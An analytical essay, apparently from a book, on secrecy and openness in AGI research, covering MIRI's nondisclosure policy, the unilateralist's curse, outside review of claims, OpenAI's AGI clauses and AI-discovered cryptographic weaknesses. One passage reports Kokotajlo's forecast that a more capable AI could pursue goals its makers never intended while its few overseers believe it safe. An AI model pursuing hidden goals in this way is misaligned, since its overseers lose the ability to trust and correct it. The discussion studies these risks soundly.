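MIRI, where Taylor had worked, made secrecy its normal practice in 2018. Most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, explained this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy and described in general terms the work it would cover.

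MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI that people could understand and control better than gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. It didn't expect the results to compete with ordinary AI, or even to sort pictures of cats, any time soon. It mostly wanted "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity, which had baffled him at ten, as it had baffled the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could reason about it clearly, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

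One reason for the policy was that the research might help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance whether it would. MIRI's ideas might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and a lower limit for each result and makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Or they might be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but helped researchers discover the methods that can.

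This worry applies only if the research at least partly succeeds. It also applies only if AGI is some way off, because a new theory would hardly affect the first AGI if existing methods were about to produce it. Soares said this himself, and added that MIRI's staff disagreed about how near AGI was. Publishing was therefore most dangerous if AGI was far away, whereas Taylor had written about groups that thought it was close.

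MIRI's other reasons for secrecy would have applied even to research that was going to fail, so a builder can hold them while thinking that the project is a long shot. Its researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and that they had more ideas at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. Explaining unfinished work to outsiders takes time, and MIRI was in a hurry. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from it. He compared the unfinished work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

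In a later discussion of MIRI, someone defended strict secrecy by arguing that it is too late to set up rules for keeping a dangerous secret once you have one. Clark similarly defended OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as practice.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, raise money, and work with people elsewhere who cared about the same problems. MIRI would also get less criticism and advice from visitors and other scientists. He expected these losses to be substantial but thought the research would still go faster overall.

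Soares may have underrated how much criticism MIRI would lose by not publishing. He reported that people looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it got excited about its theories, and that readers of its papers often misunderstood their point. He concluded that outsiders hadn't been getting much out of the papers anyway. But readers' confusion can also be a sign that a theory is unclear or doesn't matter much, and an organisation that stops publishing will see fewer such signs.

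Like MIRI, the AI safety organisation Conjecture adopted secrecy because it worried about spreading dangerous ideas, but it put more weight on what is lost through secrecy. Its secrecy policy describes 99% of ideas as "brain food" that is valuable only when shared. The policy also points out that one secret is easier to keep than a hundred, and easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

### What happened to the research

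In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon, and that some staff hoped it would eventually give them a way to work on every basic problem in making AI safe. A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

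MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said more mildly that the organisation had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and others tried to rescue the research, because many people at MIRI still thought the theory had some merit. Part of the reason for giving up was that Soares thought AGI might arrive before such slow work could be useful. MIRI repeated his judgement without softening it when it published a new strategy in 2024.

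The project's failure is hardly any evidence that secrecy ruined the research. Suppose such an ambitious project has a 10% chance of success in the open and a 5% chance in secret. It would then fail 90% of the time in the open and 95% of the time in secret. One failure therefore favours the view that secrecy halves the chance of success, over the view that it does no harm, by a likelihood ratio of about 1.06.

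The failure also doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. The research was meant to make AI understandable, and it could have failed at that and still produced a way to make AI more powerful. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because they haven't seen the research. MIRI had several other reasons for secrecy that didn't depend on success, and it is fair to judge those by whether its researchers thought more freely and worked faster. They said they did, but nobody could compare them with a similar team that published.

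The outcome does count against the confidence MIRI's staff had in 2018 that their research was opening up. They had admitted that outsiders would have to take this largely on trust, since they had few demonstrations to show. In 2019, a donor who believed them could learn that the work was going badly only from what MIRI chose to report. MIRI had expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, but donors kept giving. It received about $6.4 million in 2020 and decided that it didn't need a formal fundraiser that winter.

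MIRI's researchers, though, had ideas about what progress should look like, and they noticed when it didn't come. MIRI gave up its main project after about three years and said so publicly. If no evidence could have changed their minds, they would have carried on for decades, as Lenat did with Cyc in public view.

Secrecy made the failure less useful to other people. A researcher who reads only that MIRI's project largely failed can't tell whether the theory was wrong or MIRI carried it out badly. Anyone with the same theory would want to know which before spending three years on it, since a correct theory might be worth trying again.

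### The case for developing AGI in the open

MIRI expected outsiders to contribute little to its work. Ben Goertzel and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had argued in 2016 that a wide community would make AGI better and safer. They and their colleagues had published an article and a petition supporting transparent AI, and critics replied that open code would give AGI to dangerous people.

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) answered an essay that imagined a malicious "Dr. Evil", a careless "Dr. Amoral" and a responsible "Dr. Good". In that essay, secrecy would keep Dr. Good's work away from the other two. Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was really good. He cited Volkswagen, which was able to misdescribe its cars' emissions-control software because the software was a trade secret.

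He also doubted that a secret project could get far. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it, and thought governments could find and stop such projects if the public demanded it. This argument applies only to designs that need that much computing power. A design that would run on a few ordinary machines is much easier to hide, and publishing it would help far more people to use it.

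Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, conceded that a particular finished AGI might be safer in the hands of a well-chosen group. But openness also affects what sort of AGI people build. He expected a varied community to notice more problems than a closed team, and thought a company's commercial goals would lead its staff to overlook some risks. A small group of excellent researchers could still take the open code and improve it in their own way. So the choice might be between a worse AGI owned by one group and a better one owned by nobody. A malicious person is more likely to get hold of the open one, but Goertzel thought well-meaning people were more likely to have an accident with the closed one.

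He made an exception for an AGI that depends on one fairly simple trick. If anyone who knows the trick can build something dramatically better than everything before it, there is a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. Secrecy does less good if AGI needs many complicated parts and years of gradual improvement, because employees take what they know to new jobs and outside experts have more parts to improve.

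This exception is hard to apply because a lone builder almost always thinks they have found a trick. Whether the exception applies depends on whether the trick works, and secrecy makes that harder to find out. Goertzel was himself trying to build AGI, through an open project called OpenCog. His view that AGI would combine many different components matched his own design, so his case for openness rests partly on confidence in his own approach.

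### What to hide and what to show

People who argue about openness in general often have different things in mind. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, looked at several kinds separately. His assessments, which he called tentative, come out roughly like this:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Mostly good in the near term, but risky in the last stages before very advanced AI |
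| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Clearly good, unless it gives away too much else |
| What its systems can do, and what it expects next | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Its goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

His main worry about sharing code was that it would bring competitors closer together. Suppose the leading developer has finished a powerful AI and needs six more months to make it safe. If the developer is a year ahead, it can take the six months. If everyone has the same code, somebody less careful may overtake it, so it has to choose between safety and staying ahead. It would face the same choice over a safety measure that made the AI a hundred times slower.

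Bostrom thought that outsiders might help more with making AI safe than with making it powerful. Builders can fool themselves more easily about safety because they get clearer feedback about what a system can do. They see when a program fails a test of its abilities, but a dangerous flaw may stay hidden until much later. Before Challenger was lost, 24 safe shuttle flights had reassured NASA's managers. If Bostrom is right, secrecy harms builders' judgement about safety more than their judgement about power, and errors about safety are the ones that could cause a disaster.

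He noted an exception for groups that are unusually altruistic and careful, since outsiders might care less about safety than they do. It is hard for a group to judge whether this exception applies to itself, because most teams working on AGI would presumably like to think they are unusually careful.

Sutskever had proposed to Musk a plan to be open at first and more secretive later. Bostrom saw the attraction of such a plan, because early ideas will probably have spread by the time they are dangerous. But he pointed out that it removes one of the main reasons for openness, which is to reassure everyone else that they will share in the benefits. Rivals have little reason to be reassured by openness that the developer can withdraw when it starts to matter.

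Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for much the same reason as Bostrom: he thought it would intensify the race. In 2025 he explained for AI Futures that he had changed his mind because companies were already racing about as hard as they could, and he expected the Chinese government to find out what they were doing regardless of what they told the public. He gave the example of the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from the US Congress but not from Stalin. Secrecy can therefore prevent oversight of a project even when rivals learn about it anyway.

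Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after first achieving it. He expected them to stay silent for longer about AGI, while using it to automate their own research. Perhaps a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking that the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Those people would have strong motives for believing that they hadn't taken any terrible risks. He thought the most likely result was that the people in charge would believe their AI was safe when it was more capable than people and had goals its makers hadn't intended.

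Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere, and they settled the question among themselves with calculations. Kokotajlo expected equally serious disputes inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more guesswork. His proposed compromise would let thousands of outside researchers study the systems and join these disputes while the weights stayed secret.

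His argument is about large companies with determined rivals, and part of it doesn't apply to somebody working alone. Nobody is spying on an unknown builder, so a lone builder might manage to keep the secret. The part about judgement applies very well, because even a few dozen people checking their own company's work may be too few, and a lone builder has only one person to check it.

### The unilateralist's curse

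These arguments mostly favour showing the work to more people, but there is a strong argument for silence when many people have the same dangerous idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best, and each honestly estimates the action's value. The member with the highest estimate acts, and that estimate is probably too high. The optimizer's curse has the same cause, except that here the selection is among different people's estimates instead of one person's options.

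The design of the hydrogen bomb was one of the best-kept secrets in science until the late 1970s. Four governments are thought to have known it, and each had decided not to reveal it. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good, so they worked out the design and published it. Their decision was enough to end the secrecy, no matter how many other people had considered the matter and decided to keep quiet.

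Suppose that publishing a design would do one unit of net harm, and that people's estimates of its value have errors with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. If N people have the idea and judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

| People with the idea | Chance that at least one publishes | Chance that all the others stay silent |
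|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 4% |

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each person becomes reluctant enough to act alone that the group no longer acts too often. The group could discuss the question and vote. People who can't talk to each other could imagine how a vote would go, or require a higher estimate of the value before acting. In one version of the model, where the true values spread as widely as the errors, a person should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 when one other person is in the same position, or more than 1 when three others are. People can still disagree with the majority as long as they don't act on that disagreement.

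The advice for a builder who wants to publish is to ask who else could have published the same thing and why they didn't. If five capable people considered publishing and all decided against it, the builder should suspect that their own estimate of the danger is too low. But this inference holds only if the others stayed silent because they judged publication dangerous. As the LessWrong answer about powerful ideas explained, people are more often silent because they don't believe in an idea or have never thought of it.

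The curse is strongest in the last column of the table, where there are 20 people, but one person's restraint achieves very little there unless the others show restraint too. If the other 19 follow their own estimates, there is only a 4% chance that they all stay silent, so the twentieth person's silence will almost certainly make no difference. Szilard faced this problem in 1939, when Joliot's group could end the attempt at secrecy by declining to join it.

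The model also assumes that everyone's errors are independent. If the 20 builders all trust the same mistaken theory, they will all overestimate the danger, and a vote among them will only confirm their mistake. Publishing might then help, because a reader could spot the mistake and save the builders years of work.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends and fear of punishment. It cites people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust. It suggests that people who want silence should instead give specific reasons for expecting harm.

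Bostrom and colleagues had already discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They admitted that history might not support their principle, but suspected that people remember such acts better when they turn out well. They also thought any net benefit from them could have come from offsetting an even stronger habit of obedience. Several of the famous examples also fit the model badly, because it assumes that people want the same thing and differ only about the facts. The officials Schindler deceived, for example, didn't share his aims.

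One commenter on the reply suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A group's opinions are more accurate if its members form them separately, so the group shouldn't discourage anyone from disagreeing. It can still ask members to consult each other before doing something they can't undo, such as publishing a design.

A team can be too secretive for the same mathematical reason. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse is reversed when any one member can block an action. Suppose a team of five has a harmless design and would benefit from showing it to an outside expert, but any member can veto this. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the design too risky to show, there is a 58% chance that at least one vetoes and the expert never sees it.

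## Outside checks in place of the builder's word

Even when a team agrees to show its design to an outside expert, everyone else has only the team's word and the expert's. In a LessWrong discussion of secret AI research, one participant suggested three ways to convince people that you have a secret without revealing it: demonstrating what it does, having a third party evaluate it in private, and doing public work that is impressive in the same way you say the secret is.

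### Demonstrations

A demonstration works best when an outsider can choose the task and easily recognise success. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that such an attack is extremely easy to verify. The attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so the researchers can share their code and anyone can check that it recovers secret keys and forges signatures.

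They could even have kept the code to themselves. An outsider could create a key, pick a message and ask them to forge a signature on it. Nobody produces a valid signature by luck, so a single success would be almost conclusive. The outsider would learn very little about the method.

The other attack was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but it often takes an expert to tell whether the theorem it proves is the right one. Handing over a proof also usually reveals the method, so it doesn't help someone who wants to keep the method secret.

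A claim about AGI is even harder to check, because no single task would settle it. A builder who picks the task can try fifty and show the best one. The builder also has to decide whether to keep the design secret before there is a working system to demonstrate. Rivals would learn from a demonstration that such a system is possible. A demonstration is also better evidence of power than of safety, since a system that does everything asked of it when demonstrated may still do harm in a situation nobody tried.

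Even an independent test can give very different results depending on how the tester sets it up. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra puzzles in which it had to work out the aim and the rules for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Both scores are real, but someone who saw only the first would think Astra much less capable than someone who saw only the second.

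### Private review and public work

A reviewer can assess the reasons for expecting a design to work before anyone builds it. The LessWrong writer with the AGI architecture had roughly this in mind. Other people then have to trust the reviewer and trust the builder to report all the reviews.

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good designs and 30% of bad ones, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a builder asks five such reviewers and they judge independently, the chance of at least one approval is 83% for a bad design and nearly 100% for a good one. If outsiders hear only that "an expert has looked at this and thinks it could work", the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. The builder can restore it to 3 by naming one reviewer in advance and promising to publish the verdict whatever it is.

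Reviewers also have reasons to be cautious, since one who recommends publishing a design as harmless could be blamed for a disaster, while one who recommends secrecy because it might work will probably never be proved wrong. Agreement that a design should stay secret is therefore weaker evidence than agreement that it works. A reviewer who shares the builder's theory is also likely to miss the same flaws. Each additional reviewer could leak the secret.

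Outsiders can judge a researcher by public work without learning the secret. One LessWrong participant would fund secret research by people with a good public record, and had Yudkowsky in mind. Another replied that many people in AI claim to have important secrets and have done fairly impressive work, but not nearly impressive enough to suggest they could build AGI. This participant thought that, without better evidence, outsiders should put the chance that a particular researcher's secrets would produce AGI at about zero.

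Both can be right, because public work is good evidence for claims about secret work only when the two are about equally difficult. A chess grandmaster who claims to have found a strong new opening is probably telling the truth, but a tournament record would be very little evidence for a claim to have solved chess.

### Who should do the reviewing

People were arguing about who could judge an AGI project long before any project was advanced enough to judge. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a plan for making a very powerful AI benevolent, when his institute still meant to build one. He opposed regulation and trusted instead that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the safety problems.

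He doubted committees for several reasons. He expected a committee to enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible to it, and almost everyone he had heard from wanted to restrain AI with an unbreakable command, which he thought would fail. He thought a review board could help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that the board might do more damage by imposing its ideas on all the others. He also saw no reason to expect a committee of distinguished scientists to work out how to make AI safe if it couldn't work out how to build AI.

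He also thought that nobody could check what mattered most. An inspector might confirm that a design had certain features, but not that its programmers had been honest with themselves while teaching the AI what was good. He compared such a law to one requiring well-organised code. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked organised. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project for themselves, using test problems and performance measures.

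Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error. He objected mainly that researchers would not choose what the most powerful AIs valued. Those AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and the companies and governments that owned them would want profit or power. A researcher with a breakthrough would publish it, sell it, or already work for one of these organisations. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, as Hibbard said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. He therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to create an agency that would monitor AI development and enforce rules, as agencies already did for cars and household chemicals.

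Yudkowsky was mostly worried about reviewers' competence, and Hibbard about builders' motives. A brilliant team can have bad motives or a bad employer, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rebut Hibbard's. Hibbard was also right about the computers, since the strongest models now come from companies with enormous data centres. But good motives don't make a regulator competent, and Hibbard said little about how his agency would recognise a safe design.

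Checking is often much easier than building, which makes Yudkowsky's argument that people who can't build AI can't review it weaker than it looks. Somebody who could never have found the attack on HAWK can verify it in an afternoon, and Feynman, who had never built a rocket engine, could see from the engines' record that NASA's figures were wrong. Those checks relied on a clear test or a long record, though, and an untested AGI design has neither. In that case, a board that publishes its opinion may be safer than one that imposes a design, because it can still expose a weak argument and does less harm when it is mistaken.

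Yudkowsky expected his own project to be among those that could handle the problem without a regulator. He later disowned his writing from that period.

### A written procedure for secrets

A team can also commit in advance to rules about secrets, as MIRI did when it made secrecy its default. Conjecture went further in 2022 by publishing the procedure it would follow. Every project would be secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could discuss a private one with certain groups, such as another AI safety organisation. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, would be the "infohazard coordinator" and know about every secret and private project.

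| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Make a new project secret | Anyone can ask, and the coordinator agrees unless there is a strong objection |
| Tell one more person a secret | The project's members, with the coordinator having the last word |
| Move a project from secret to private | All the members and the coordinator |
| Make a private project public | All the members, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
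| Judge whether a leak was deliberate | The coordinator |

Conjecture wanted short lists because a group becomes much less likely to keep a secret as it grows. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, there is only a 21% chance that all of them do. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret would be dismissed, including executives. If Leahy came under suspicion, the next person in line would judge the case, perhaps with outside help. Staff who were asked directly could say they were following a secrecy policy and explain why.

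These rules made it far easier to make something secret than to make it public. Conjecture recommended starting a project as secret if it could conceivably help make AI more capable. By default, people were to share secrets by talking rather than in writing. Publication required everyone's agreement, so a single overcautious member could block it. Conjecture chose this bias deliberately because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

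The outside approval is the most useful part for anyone who doubts a builder's judgement. When the policy came out, Conjecture was still looking for people to give this approval and was considering Yudkowsky, who had once been very doubtful about review boards, among others. But Conjecture would consult these outsiders only about publishing. The procedure doesn't require anyone to find out whether a secret idea works, so a worthless idea could stay on the secret list for years. Although the rules are sensible, people outside the company can't see whether it follows them.

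### Rules triggered by a claim of AGI

Other rules take effect when somebody is close to building AGI, or says they have built it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed this clause among the ways the company had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome.

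The charter doesn't say who should estimate a rival's chance of success. If the rival's own estimate were enough, any sufficiently confident builder could claim OpenAI's help. If OpenAI made the estimate, it would be deciding whether to give up a race it wanted to win, and the rival would have to show its secrets to a competitor. An unconventional design would also need very strong evidence. Somebody who starts at 0.5%, the figure based on 200 past failures, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach an even chance.

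In December 2023 VERSES, a company working on a theory of intelligence called active inference, tried to use the clause. It published *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* in *The New York Times*, announcing a "significant internal breakthrough". VERSES said its programs matched and often beat the best existing methods while learning from far less data, and it believed it qualified for OpenAI's assistance. It also quoted Sam Altman, who had recently said language models alone probably wouldn't lead to AGI and another breakthrough was needed.

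Wright (2023), in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, noted that the letter contained few technical details. The letter's claim about data was specific enough to test, but VERSES gave no scores and didn't name the tests. It also didn't estimate its chance of building AGI within two years. It said it was still at an early stage, so it's hard to see how the clause could have applied. To its credit, VERSES invited OpenAI to evaluate the work and asked for support only if the work held up.

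OpenAI went on competing. In January 2026, about a month after the two years ended, VERSES was cutting roughly half its staff, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI slashes work force in half* (2026). The next month VERSES (2026) announced that both founders had resigned for personal reasons. These events don't refute active inference, since a company can fail with a sound theory, but they would be surprising if VERSES had been more likely than not to build AGI in those two years.

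A copy of the charter saved in June 2026 still contained the clause. By then OpenAI had also published a newer statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which doesn't mention stepping aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. If Brockman is right, no rival can come close to building AGI before OpenAI does, so the clause may have lost its purpose. But neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society pointed out.

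### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft tied money to the same question. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over seven years. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That definition is too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. Under a 2023 agreement that later became public, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could earn its early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, a total of about $100 billion.

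A builder with that contract has a financial reason to declare success. In October 2025 the two companies added an outside check. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first.

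The panel was a sensible answer to a conflict of interest, but it protected Microsoft rather than the public. The announcement didn't name the experts or the test they would use, and it didn't require OpenAI to take any new safety precautions once the experts had verified AGI. Because the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, it could have stopped a false claim but would have had no role if OpenAI had built something dangerous and kept quiet.

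The arrangement seems to have lasted about six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. It would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and the technology site The Verge both took this to mean that the clause had ended. When Brockman said five months later that AGI had arrived, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

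The 2025 agreement also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. The limits were much higher than anything then in use. Applying this rule didn't require anyone to recognise AGI. The companies could settle a dispute about computing power by looking at the records, even if they disagreed for years about whether a machine was generally intelligent.

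### Precautions triggered by tests

A developer can tie precautions to particular abilities in much the same way. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These made it harder to steal the model's weights or to get its help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the safeguards. But it could no longer clearly rule this out through testing, as it had for earlier models, and it treated that uncertainty as sufficient reason to add them.

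Taking precautions unless tests rule out danger misses fewer dangerous models than waiting for tests to prove danger, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Tests seem to prove danger in 60 of the dangerous models and 27 of the harmless ones, and seem to rule it out in 5 of the dangerous models and 540 of the harmless ones. The rest of the results are unclear. Taking precautions unless danger is ruled out would then miss 5 dangerous models instead of 40, but would cause 360 false alarms instead of 27.

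| Rule | Dangerous models with safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Act if tests show danger | 60 of 100 | 27 of 900 |
| Act unless tests rule danger out | 95 of 100 | 360 of 900 |

The more cautious rule puts safeguards on 35 additional dangerous models and, unnecessarily, on 333 additional harmless ones. It is the better rule if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is more than about ten times as bad as restricting a harmless one. That seems likely when the danger is help with biological weapons, especially since customers could still use Opus 4 for nearly everything else.

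Anthropic could apply this rule without deciding whether Opus 4 was close to AGI or relying on its staff's general optimism about the model. Under the rule, the company still chose which danger to test for, designed most of the tests, and decided what would count as ruling the danger out. A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could write an easier test. It could also relax its standards when a release was due, as NASA did before Challenger.

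A high danger rating can also be good advertising. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking abilities "critical" and would at first limit the strongest of them to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, so they had to persuade investors that their products were valuable and governments that the risks were acceptable. The testers can at least find out whether the abilities are real, which makes this precaution easier to check than one based on a company secret.

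Altman and Brockman have since made a broader proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The companies would need to agree on how to measure progress. For example, if a step began at 80% on ARC Prize's puzzles, Astra would have reached it with one set of software and fallen well short with the other.

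### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography put several of these checks to use within a week. On Wednesday 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it but gave no details. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that eight large technology companies backed the call, while the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

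On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the warning was separate from Anthropic's theoretical attack on the newer, post-quantum standards, published that Monday, though some people had connected the two. He said the warning concerned algorithms in use now. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On Saturday Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries the NSA had mentioned. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there.

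The companies gave no public demonstration. They could in principle have broken a key chosen by an outsider, but that would have revealed which algorithm was weak, and it may be impossible if the attack takes too much computation. However, Anthropic had published a comparable attack, on HAWK, in July with enough detail for others to check, so it was already believable that its models could find a flaw in a cryptographic system.

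Their behaviour was evidence too. Both companies brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to do that much work over a weakness they didn't believe in, so it shows that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

The British statement is the strongest evidence available to the public, because Whitehouse's agency was not selling an AI model and would have looked foolish if the discovery had turned out false. But the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner, the NSA, through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't explain how the discovery had been checked. The statement is a second opinion only if British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves instead of relying on the NSA's analysis. The NSA could have had a reason to keep quiet about a weakness it might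 exploit, so its advice to replace the affected systems quickly makes its warning more believable.

The companies' agreement with each other is harder to weigh. Two rivals who independently find a flaw are much less likely to be mistaken than one company alone. But they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check that neither had heard about the other's work. It also isn't public whether they found the same weakness or different ones. If they did work independently, that also suggests somebody else could soon do the same, and the companies themselves pointed out that there are laboratories outside America.

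The secret therefore only has to last until people replace the vulnerable systems, but that could take years. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for replacing the most important ones. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic. Most people don't have to judge the secret evidence, because their devices will update automatically and the advice to switch was sound before anyone found these weaknesses.

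Outsiders had much less information for judging the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Nobody had said publicly which algorithms were affected or how much computing power an attack would take, and Whitehouse would not say whether it needed a quantum computer. He expected the weakness to remain a matter for governments and out of criminals' reach, but an independent cryptographer can't test that forecast without those details. A bank with two old systems that use different algorithms, and enough staff to replace only one this winter, can't tell from these statements which to replace first.
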